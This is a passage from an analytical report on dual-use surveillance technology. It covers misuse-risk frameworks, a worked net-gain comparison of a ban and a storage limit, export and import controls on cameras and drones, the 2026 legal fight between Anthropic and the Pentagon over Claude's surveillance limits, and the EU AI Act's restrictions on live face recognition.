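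The list of uses has to be selective, because almost anything could be put to bad use. Forge counts an item as dual use only if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will build it into an improvised one. A threat exists when a group intends the bad use, so threats vary with time and place. For example, Forge considers a pair of scissors dual use between the airport security check and the exit from baggage claim, but not before or after.

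That definition concerns weapons, but an analyst can apply it to surveillance by replacing the weapon with harmful monitoring. The analyst then has to say what makes monitoring harmful, because Forge also points out that any such classification rests on a set of values, which the analyst should state openly. For example, someone who regards police flights over a lawful protest as a crowd safety measure will classify them as a good use.

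Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, adds three questions about each bad use: what type of risk it poses, who pursues it and whom it harms. Hähnel rejects the view that dual use lies only in the object, a view that leads governments to draw up lists of controlled goods. No list is complete, and a list based on possible danger alone could include knives and computers. The third question is especially useful for surveillance because the people a camera network harms may never have heard of it.

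### The smallest addition

Sometimes a tiny change turns a beneficial tool into a harmful one. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment with MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalised molecules it expected to be toxic. Two researchers reversed that preference by swapping a 1 and a 0. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop, the program had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Using the list would still have required making the chemicals, which is much harder to do unnoticed.

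The researchers later wrote that they had been "naive in thinking about the potential misuse of our trade". Evans (2022) quotes this in *When All Research Is Dual Use* and argues that whether anyone asks about misuse depends as much on institutional culture, economics and politics as on the science. This is a reason for agencies to make this step a routine part of purchasing, so that it doesn't depend on one engineer raising the question.

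In surveillance, the addition may be a lens, a collection of named faces, a longer retention period or only a new recipient. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps to find additions of that last kind. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than secrecy, so patients lose no privacy when they tell doctors about their symptoms. Five parameters describe a flow, and an analyst records their values before and after a change. The table does this for an invented case in which a rescue agency passes its search records to immigration officers.

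| Parameter | During the search | After the agency shares its records |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: whom the information is about | A lost hiker | The hiker and other people the drone detected |
| Sender | The drone crew | The rescue agency |
| Recipient | The ground team | Immigration officers |
| Type of information | A position | Positions, times and pictures |
| Transmission principle: the condition for sharing | To save the person | On request, without the person's knowledge |

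All five parameters have changed, even though the drone is the same. Nissenbaum uses the method against the argument that a street camera records only what any passer-by could see. People can see a passer-by who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through a camera, so the transmission principle has changed.

A change in how information flows is a reason for suspicion, which the analyst must then assess. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the established norm, then compares how the old and new practices affect people's interests, ethical and political values such as free speech, and the purposes of the setting itself. A patient who fears exposure may lie to a doctor or stay away, which harms public health as well as the patient. Likewise, if police check documents at a shelter, survivors may avoid it, which defeats the purpose of opening it. The same test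 can support sharing information, as when doctors report an infectious disease.

The theory has two gaps that matter for surveillance. First, its five parameters describe information passing from one party to another, so they don't cover a police force searching its own old footage for a new purpose. Nissenbaum has become increasingly persuaded that a sixth parameter, use, may be necessary. Second, raw data such as bare GPS coordinates appear to have no meaning and so fall outside the norms entirely. A rescue drone may output only a coordinate, but if the same warm shape appears at the same place every night, that coordinate shows where somebody sleeps.

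### Risk and governability

Steps four and five come from Tucker's framework. Its four measures of misuse risk are how accessible the technology is, how easily someone can misuse it, how much harm that would do and how soon it could happen. Analysts rate each as high, medium or low.

It helps to divide the harm from surveillance into severity and scale. Stalking seriously harms one person, while a database of journeys may slightly harm each of a million drivers and seriously harm a few. Hussain, who tested ChatGPT's willingness to help with surveillance, lists circumstances that earlier research links to harm: monitoring without consent, potentially across a whole population; the targeting of political dissent; and automated consequences. An analyst can use these as warning signs when choosing a rating.

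Tucker rated how governable a technology is by its maturity, the number of scientific disciplines it combines, whether it is mainly hardware or information, how fast it is advancing and how far it has spread internationally. A city can count and remove the cameras on its poles, but it has much less control over a face-matching program, which anyone with a copy can run on old footage.

Tucker's team applied both sets of ratings to 14 technologies. Only one, a type of miniature chemical reactor, rated high on both risk and governability, and Tucker and Kirk Bansak recommended dealing with it first. Five others, with a mix of high and medium ratings, came next. This ranking directs effort to problems that governments can do something about. "Governance" here includes voluntary codes and informal measures as well as law.

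Applied to three surveillance systems, the procedure gives the results below. The ratings are judgements, and another analyst could defend different ones.

| Step | Thermal search drone that reports only positions | Same drone with zoom and face matching | Plate-reader network with 30-day storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Drone, thermal camera and person detector | The same, plus a telephoto camera, matching software and a gallery of named faces | Roadside cameras, shared database and hotlists |
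| Good use | Finding a lost hiker at night | Finding a missing child in a crowd | Finding a stolen car or a missing driver |
| Feared use | Soldiers or police finding people in hiding | Police naming the people at a protest | An officer tracking a former partner; an agency looking for people to deport |
| Smallest addition | A patrol goes to the position instead of a rescue team | A different list of faces | A new reason for searching |
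| Severity | High for people in hiding, low for others | High | High |
| Scale | Low | Medium | High |
| Ease | Medium: a crew must fly each search | Medium: needs a gallery and a usable view of the face | High: an officer types in a plate |
| Governability | Medium: the maker can restrict the output, but similar drones are on sale worldwide | Low: police can match faces later from any recording | High: fixed cameras, one database, one storage setting |
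| Where to intervene first | Rules on who receives positions, and deletion after the search | No gallery without separate approval | Shorter storage and checks of the search logs |

None of the three needs new equipment for the bad use. Removing the drone's zoom lens and gallery prevents it from naming people in a crowd, but a fugitive from a repressive government can still be in danger as soon as the drone reports their position. The plate-reader network records the least about any person's appearance but rates highest on scale and ease, because it runs all day and an officer can search it from a desk.

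### Where to intervene

For the last step, Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into a chain of three stages, in which someone gains the ability to misuse a technology and does so, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. A city can act at the first stage by declining to buy face matching, at the second by deleting license plate records after a day so that a stalker finds little, and at the third by prosecuting the stalker.

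Anderljung and Hazell warn that limits on capabilities tend to be blunt, because they take effect before anybody knows what a particular user will do. A later measure can draw on more facts, such as a log of 600 searches for the same two people. They consider capability limits justified when measures at the other stages don't work well enough, when the harm is very large, or when a limit hardly affects good uses. Some capability limits also help with the response. For example, requiring a personal login for every search prevents very few searches but makes it possible to trace who ran them.

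Defining misuse as intentional excludes accidents. That is too narrow for surveillance, because a driver held at gunpoint over a mistyped license plate suffers the same harm as one targeted deliberately. An estimate of expected harm should therefore include errors.

### Comparing a ban with a storage limit

Almost every limit on a harmful use also hinders some good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. A simple way to compare limits is to subtract the benefit lost from the harm prevented. If a system provides benefit *B* and causes expected harm *H*, and a limit removes a share *h* of the harm and a share *b* of the benefit, then

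net gain = *hH* − *bB*

Suppose a plate-reader network has a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 80, both invented values in the same unit. The net gain from a restriction is the harm it removes minus the benefit it removes. A ban that removes 90 per cent of both has a net gain of 0.9 × 80 − 0.9 × 100 = 72 − 90 = −18, which leaves people worse off than no limit at all. A storage limit that removes 70 per cent of the harm and 5 per cent of the benefit is clearly worthwhile, with a net gain of 0.7 × 80 − 0.05 × 100 = 56 − 5 = +51.

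Anderljung and Hazell express the trade-off as a product of two ratios. The Value Ratio is harm divided by benefit, *H*/*B*. The Targetedness Ratio is a limit's effect on misuse divided by its effect on use, here *h*/*b*. (They invert the second ratio in one description, but their formula and the rest of their argument match this version.) The product, *hH*/*bB*, exceeds 1 exactly when the net gain is positive. It is 0.8 for the ban and 11.2 for the storage limit.

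The ratio shows whether a limit is worth having, but it can rank limits badly. A rule that removed 1 per cent of the harm and 0.01 per cent of the benefit would have a ratio of 80, the highest of the three, but a net gain of only 0.79.

The ranking also changes if the harm is larger or if users evade the storage limit, for example by copying records to another database before the deadline. The table assumes throughout that the benefit is 100 and that a ban removes 90 per cent of both harm and benefit.

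| Expected harm | Share of harm the storage limit removes | Net gain of the ban | Net gain of the storage limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70% | −18 | +51 |
| 80 | 20% (widely evaded) | −18 | +11 |
| 200 | 70% | +90 | +135 |
| 200 | 20% (widely evaded) | +90 | +35 |
| 1,000 | 70% | +810 | +695 |

If the storage limit works, the ban is better only when the expected harm exceeds 425. If people evade the limit so that it removes just 20 per cent of the harm, the ban is better above about 121. Events in Afghanistan suggest that a fingerprint register of soldiers could belong in the last row if their government may fall to their enemies. In that case, the safest course may be not to create the register.

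Users can evade bans too. If rescuers obey a ban while most abusers ignore it, the ban could remove 90 per cent of the original benefit of 100 but only 10 per cent of the original harm of 80. The result would be a net loss of 82, because the ban would remove 90 units of benefit and only 8 of harm.

### Assessment schemes since 2025

Governments have begun to require some of these steps for AI. In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires most civilian agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil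 rights, its costs and plans for reassessment. It must also include an independent review and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

The memorandum partly covers the third step. It treats a significant change of purpose or context as a modification of the system, even if the software stays the same, and assessments must specify when such modifications will trigger a new assessment. But the seven required items do not include a list of who else might use the system or what they might do with it.

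From December 2, 2027, *Article 27* of the EU AI Act will require public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy most kinds of high-risk AI. Several organisations have already published tools for this. Catalonia's data protection authority offers free software that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out a five-phase assessment for public bodies.

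*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded AI researchers that conflicts directly with the net-gain sum. The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately, on four levels, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. This prevents a large benefit to many people from cancelling a severe harm to a few. The threat to a stalked woman's safety keeps its own rating however many cars the police recover, whereas in a net-gain sum enough recovered cars will always outweigh it.

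Separate ratings make it harder to choose between two imperfect limits, though, since a storage rule may protect privacy better while a login rule protects against stalking. An analyst can first use the ratings to rule out any option that leaves a severe risk to someone's rights, then compare the rest by net gain.

Brenneis's *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (2025) recommends checklists, registering a study's plans in advance and ethics committee review for research that has not yet become a product. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that one early review is not enough because, even if researchers have good intentions when a committee questions them, others may later deploy the system where oversight is fragmented.

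### When the feared user owns the system

Much dual-use analysis was designed to keep dangerous technology from outsiders, such as a terrorist who steals a pathogen or a state that copies a design. Tucker assumed that certain potential actors had malign intent, because guessing at their motives would go beyond the evidence. Moodie thinks this is an oversimplification. One of the book's case studies describes how an insecticide, Amiton, became the basis for a nerve agent only because a network of officials and companies adapted it.

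In surveillance, the feared user is often the lawful owner. In those cases Tucker's measure of accessibility is of little use, because a police chief already has access. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that suppliers check customers against lists of known scammers and possible terrorists, but a sheriff's office would easily pass. Forge noticed a version of this problem, which is that the most advanced states are the ones that regulate dual-use items. If the worry is what those states will do themselves, the remedy has to come from domestic politics or from scientists who refuse to take part.

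The Department of Homeland Security's record in 2026 shows a risk of letting owners assess themselves. The American memorandum gave agencies until April 3 to document their safeguards for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department published its update months late, in July. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had moved a licence-plate reading tool, in use since September 2025, back to "pilot" status without explanation and deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had previously read "in-progress".

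Pilot projects are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and meet other conditions. The inventory included no explanation of how a tool already in operation for months met these conditions. In the same update, the department retired a Coast Guard tool for detecting people in distress in the water.

Other agencies were also behind schedule. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* cites an outside analysis from shortly before the deadline, which found that none of the FBI's deployed high-impact systems had completed the required steps. But NASA and the Labor Department were among the agencies that met the deadline, according to FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*.

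Analysts can adapt the procedure to cover misuse by a system's lawful owner. The simplest change is to add the owner, its individual employees and its possible successors to the list of users. Nissenbaum's comparison already covers lawful owners, because it examines where information goes, whatever the recipient's motives. Measures at the later stages of the misuse chain, such as deletion, logs and prosecution, also work against authorized users, but somebody outside the agency has to apply them. The independent reviewer required by the memorandum may work for the same agency, as long as they did not help develop the system.

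### Weak estimates

Moodie notes that Tucker's ratings had to be subjective, and doubts that an equally expert group would always reach the same ratings. Different ratings could change which technologies a government spends money on first. Numerical estimates look more exact than ratings but may be no better founded. For example, an analyst who relied on the known cases of plate-reader misuse would estimate far less harm than one who relied on the Minnesota database audit.

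Choosing a policy may not require a precise estimate of the expected harm. With the percentages in the example, the storage limit is worthwhile once the expected harm exceeds about 7, and it remains better than a ban until the harm reaches 425. An analyst therefore only has to decide which of three ranges the harm falls into. Two people who estimate it at 30 and 300 should still choose the same policy.

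The percentages are guesses too, but a city can test some of them. Before shortening storage from 30 days to one, it could count how many solved cases in the past year depended on a record more than a day old. The harm prevented is harder to estimate, because victims of secret searches seldom know about them. Anderljung and Hazell call for empirical estimates of these trade-offs.

### The label as an excuse

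Patel and Bennett object that calling a system "dual use" can make its harmful side sound like an accident. Hähnel discusses the doctrine of double effect, a traditional moral principle that could be used to excuse such harm. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause harm they foresee but don't intend, if the means are acceptable and the good is important enough to justify the harm. A supplier could argue that it built its cameras to find missing people and merely foresaw that some officers would use them to stalk their partners.

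One reply is that the dual-use label applies to the equipment and doesn't settle how to classify a particular deployment. A drone may be dual use, but a force that flies it over every protest is using it for monitoring. The force should have to defend that use directly, and can't call it unintended once it has become routine.

In the numerical example, the system has a benefit of 100 and a harm of 80. A storage limit would prevent 56 units of the harm and reduce the benefit by 5. The supplier therefore has to justify leaving out the limit, even if it considers the harm proportionate to the benefit. It cannot do so by citing the system's overall benefit, because 95 per cent of that would remain with the limit in place.

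## Limits on who may have the technology

Rules on storage and searches apply only to people who already have a system. Governments also try to keep surveillance technology away from certain users through export licences and import bans. Suppliers can refuse to sell it or attach conditions to the sale.

### How export control works

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821) uses "dual use" to mean having both civil and military uses. Exporters apply it in four steps, and American rules follow a similar pattern.

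1. Check the list. An annex describes controlled goods, software and technical knowledge by their performance. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed item out of the EU.
2. Apply for a licence. The exporter's national government may license one sale to one buyer or a series of sales to several countries. For low-risk destinations, a general licence already exists.
3. Identify the end user. The buyer usually signs a statement about who will use the item and for what, and officials judge whether to believe it.
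4. Check the "catch-all" duties. These can require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer may use it in a dangerous way, for example in a chemical weapons programme.

The list depends on technical thresholds, and those for drones and thermal cameras don't measure how many people a system can monitor. A drone designed to fly beyond its operator's sight needs a licence if it can stay up for an hour, or if it can stay up for at least 30 minutes and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. A drone with the Matrice 4T's flight time of 49 minutes would therefore need a licence only if it could fly stably in those gusts. Many thermal cameras are exempt if they record no more than nine frames a second, which is fast enough to find a motionless hiker or to watch people walk across a square.

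The end-user check has a different weakness because officials assess the buyer at the time of sale. Before 2021, officials checking who would use Afghanistan's fingerprint equipment would have found an allied government, but the Taliban took power that year.

### Why most street cameras fall outside the rules

The EU added rules on cyber-surveillance in 2021. Wernick traces them to governments' use of such technology for repression during the Arab Spring of 2010 to 2012. The rules cover only items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Spyware that copies messages from a phone is a clear example.

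A street camera normally does not count as a cyber-surveillance item, because people can see it and it films the street instead of tapping a phone or a network. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in October 2024, cameras that film people in public places do not count, even at high resolution. Face-recognition software that searches stored video can count, but only if its maker specially designed it for covert surveillance. Most such software also has open uses, such as checking passports. A drone high overhead at night may be hard to notice, but its maker designed it to film roofs and forests as well as people.

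The word "covert" describes mass monitoring poorly, because a visible camera can discourage lawful activity every day, while hidden spyware does so only once people suspect it is there.

Article 5 covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities have warned that the buyer may use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter who discovers such a risk must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence.

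Suppose an interior ministry that has jailed peaceful protesters orders 500 street cameras and face-matching software from a Dutch company. The cameras are not on the list, and Article 5 does not cover them because they are not cyber-surveillance items. The software might be covered if the company designed it for secret use. If the Dutch government blocked the software, the ministry could still import the cameras and buy a matching program elsewhere. The regulation lets a member state require licences for unlisted items on human rights grounds, so the Dutch government could stop the cameras too, but only by adopting its own measure.

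This also limits what people can learn from licence statistics, because a country can report very few surveillance licences while its companies sell thousands of cameras that do not need one.

Wernick considers whether patent offices could help by refusing patents on surveillance methods. European patent law excludes inventions whose commercial use would offend public order or morality, but a possibility of abuse isn't enough to exclude an invention that also has acceptable uses, as almost every system in this field does. Wernick concludes that refusals would usually be undesirable, because patent offices are badly placed to judge how people will use an invention, and a published patent lets outsiders see how the system works. A refusal would also deny the inventor only exclusive rights, leaving everyone free to build the system.

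### The Entity List and Chinese camera makers

The United States can also restrict exports to specific organisations by putting them on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Anyone who wants to send American goods, software or technology to a listed organisation needs a licence, which officials often refuse. In October 2019 the department added 20 Chinese police bodies and eight companies, citing the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The companies included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii.

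Hikvision's annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, or roughly 60 per cent. Revenue had more than tripled in the five years before the listing, so growth slowed sharply. The listing may have contributed, but a company that size would probably have slowed anyway, and China's economy was weaker. Revenue also doesn't show how the cameras are used. Xinjiang's police already had their cameras, and a Chinese company can sell to them without exporting anything.

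The Commerce Department put the drone maker DJI on the same list in December 2020, accusing it of enabling high-technology surveillance in China. This restricted what American companies could sell to DJI but not what DJI could sell to Americans. According to *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (Stanley, 2026), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), DJI reportedly went on to control about 80 per cent of the American drone market.

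### The restrictions on foreign drones

In December 2025 the US government turned from exports to imports. The Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most radio equipment before anyone can sell it, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones. People could keep flying drones they already owned, and shops could keep selling previously approved models.

The security argument is that Chinese drones might secretly send data to China. A drone that inspects a power station or follows a police operation records things a foreign government might want. The restriction also gives American manufacturers room to catch up. Stanley accepts that protecting an industry can be justified and that the data risk could be real for some uses, but thinks the security fears are probably overblown in the vast majority of cases.

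Replacing the Chinese drones will be expensive. Stanley cites an $800 DJI drone whose American version cost three times as much and performed worse. At those prices, a volunteer team with $2,400 could buy three DJI drones and have three crews search separate hillsides at once, or buy one American drone and take longer to search the same area.

DJI also had about 80 per cent of the public-safety market, which includes police and fire departments. Stanley reports that many police drone operators feared a ban would cripple their programmes. Fire and rescue teams face the same problem, usually with smaller budgets. They should lose drones gradually, as old ones break and newer models stay unavailable, so an early count of grounded drones would understate the losses.

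Stanley mainly argues that the ban, together with other rules, leaves drones mostly to police, the military and large companies. Most American-made drones are designed for police and military buyers, who can pay more. Skydio, Sony and Intel all failed to compete in the consumer market. The Pentagon wants to buy 30,000 small attack drones as a first purchase, which could take up much of the country's limited production.

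Other rules affect who may fly. The FAA proposed in August 2025 to let some operators routinely fly drones out of their sight, with private companies managing the traffic. Stanley fears that those companies would decide who gets the airspace when a delivery route conflicts with a journalist filming a protest. In December 2025, Congress gave state and local police new powers to take down drones.

Part of this is a forecast, and police lose access to cheap drones too, but the effect on monitoring is easier to judge. The drones flown over the Los Angeles protest in March 2026 were made in the United States by Skydio, so the ban would not have stopped those flights. It would make it harder for a protester to film the police, or for an amateur pilot to make a discovery like the one in Texas, where drone pictures of pig's blood flowing from a slaughterhouse into a river led to criminal charges.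 The ban may reduce the risk of foreign spying, but it removes some good uses without reducing monitoring by American agencies.

### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's demand

A supplier can use a contract to limit what a customer does. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought in court over such a limit. Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that can sort through large amounts of text and pictures.

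The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but not mass surveillance of anyone else.

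In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

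On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company had received such a designation by September.

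The Pentagon argues that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. A department memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Officials said Anthropic had wanted the department to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception. At a hearing in May, a government lawyer called this "an operational veto" and said the software might contain restrictions unknown to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argues more narrowly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful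 military uses.

### Two courts reach opposite results

Judge Rita Lin, in the California court, struck down one of the two designations on August 27, along with the order to contractors. Under the law behind that designation, the risk is that an "adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the government had punished it for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic. The day after the formal designation, a senior official had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

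On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority thought the department had acted reasonably, given the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the majority found the department had acted over a contract term rather than Anthropic's opinions, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the 2018 law behind this designation much as Lin had read the law behind the first. She thought the 2018 law concerned suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product, not a contractor openly enforcing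 its own terms.

The courts applied different laws, so both results can stand for now. The courts also emphasised different facts about Claude. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The government had by then backed away from its claim about backdoor access. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. These findings are compatible, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without anyone intervening.

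The concern about refusals is therefore better founded than the concern about sabotage. How serious it is depends on whether testing would catch the refusals first. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before use, and Lin saw nothing in the record to explain why that was not enough. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, government lawyers replied at a July hearing that models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware.

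On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. A government appeal in the California case was also still pending in October.

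The department did not wait for the courts, and by September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

### What other suppliers accepted

In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) listed eight companies that had agreed to supply classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department disclosed almost nothing about the terms of the agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use." Warren objected that this standard could allow violations of civil liberties, since the department regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

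Some details of two suppliers' terms are public. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains extracts from its contract. Reuters carried a report on Google's contract but could not verify the report.

| Supplier | Limit on domestic surveillance | Means of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the dispute | No mass surveillance of Americans | The contract only |
| OpenAI, as of March 2, 2026 | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own filters and cleared staff, and can end the contract |
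| Google, as reported | The system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | No right to veto lawful decisions; Google must help adjust its safety filters on request |

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as its general rule. Its surveillance limit was weaker at first, and it added the wording in the table three days after the government blacklisted Anthropic. The new clause would bar the department from buying phone-location data to track Americans deliberately. It is less clear whether the clause protects Americans who appear in footage collected for another purpose, because it covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

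Google's reported contract wording is harder to interpret because "without appropriate human oversight" may apply only to autonomous weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the contract would allow mass surveillance with an officer in charge. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company remains committed to the principle that nobody should use AI for either purpose without such oversight.

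OpenAI argues that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's because it keeps the model on its own cloud system, where it can check for violations. That is plausible for obvious ones, but OpenAI may not be able to tell from a request to find a man in a red jacket whether he is a missing soldier or a protester. Outsiders can't check whether the limits are followed, and The Intercept (2026) criticised OpenAI for offering no proof that its safeguards would hold.

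A presidential memorandum in June made enforcement harder. According to Constantin, it requires suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. A supplier that discovered its model being used for mass surveillance might therefore need the government's permission to interrupt it. The EU AI Act would not help a supplier in the same position, because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The supplier would have to rely on its contract.

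### What each limit can reach

| Limit | Hardware | Copies of software | Domestic agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Can stop or delay listed equipment, but most street cameras and many small drones are unlisted | Covers electronic transfers of listed software, but cannot recall a copy and largely exempts public software | No effect on a police force that buys from a domestic company |
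| Import ban | Blocks new foreign models and leaves existing ones in use | Little effect, because an agency can run domestic software on any recording | Changes the brand an agency buys |
| Supplier terms | Hard to enforce after delivery, unless the equipment needs the supplier's online service | Strongest while the supplier runs the software itself | Can bind an agency until it changes supplier |

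Export control works best on specialised equipment that few countries make, such as the sensors in a long-range military drone, and works badly on software that detects people in images, because anyone can download it.

Suppliers' terms can restrict a domestic agency that export law does not cover, and they can take effect before a legislature acts. Ring and Flock prevented one use of home cameras by dropping their planned partnership. But a supplier's refusal has less effect when rivals will take the order. The Pentagon had eight other suppliers within about two months of designating Anthropic.

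None of the three limits would have stopped the Los Angeles police from buying their drone. It was American and bought for domestic use, so neither export control nor the import ban applied, and Skydio advertises its work with the department. Rules about use determine whether a police force may fly over a protest and how long it may keep the video, and they apply whichever drone it buys.

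## Limits on how the technology may be used

A legislature can limit a surveillance system by naming the purposes for which an agency may use it. For example, it can allow police to fly a drone to search for a lost child but forbid them to fly the same drone over a march. Often it adds a purpose limitation, which bars the agency from using data for any purpose other than the one it collected the data for. The European Union has such rules for live face recognition, Illinois for police drones, and several other US states for licence-plate readers.

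### Live face recognition in the European Union

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in places open to the public. This covers cameras that match people against a list as they walk past, usually by face. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing mobile face-recognition cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people.

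The Act makes three exceptions, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* sets out in full. Police may use live matching when it is strictly necessary to:

- search for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find or identify a suspect in one of the crimes on a list attached to the Act.

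A listed crime counts only if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. According to the European Commission's *Recital 33*, this threshold helps ensure that the offence is serious enough to justify live matching. The list includes rape, armed robbery, sabotage and environmental crime, but not ordinary theft. Police could use a van like London's to scan a street in Lyon for a missing child, if French law allowed it, but not for shoplifters. Routine checks on registered sex offenders, which made up much of the work in Western Australia, would also fall outside the exceptions.

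Police who want to rely on an exception must follow several steps:

1. Their country must first pass a law that permits the use. It may adopt stricter rules than the Act or allow no live matching at all.
2. The force assesses the effect on fundamental rights and registers the system in an EU database.
3. A court or an independent authority approves each use, with limits on the time, the place and the people sought.
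4. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop immediately and delete everything.
5. The force notifies the national data protection authority and the regulator that supervises AI products.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the exceptions narrow. The Act restricts why and how often they may be used, but each use still scans everyone who passes.

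The ban also covers only live matching. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats later searches of recordings, such as street-camera footage, as a separate category. The Act counts a short delay as live, so police can't escape the ban by waiting a few minutes, but they can search the recording the following week. Police will need approval for many of these later searches, but not for a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. A 2026 amendment delayed these rules until December 2027.

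The distinction between live and later matching could matter a great deal to protesters. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban events such as Budapest Pride and use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending was a minor offence punishable by a fine, so live matching would not have met the four-year threshold. Police who matched photographs days later could have argued that the ban on live matching did not apply.

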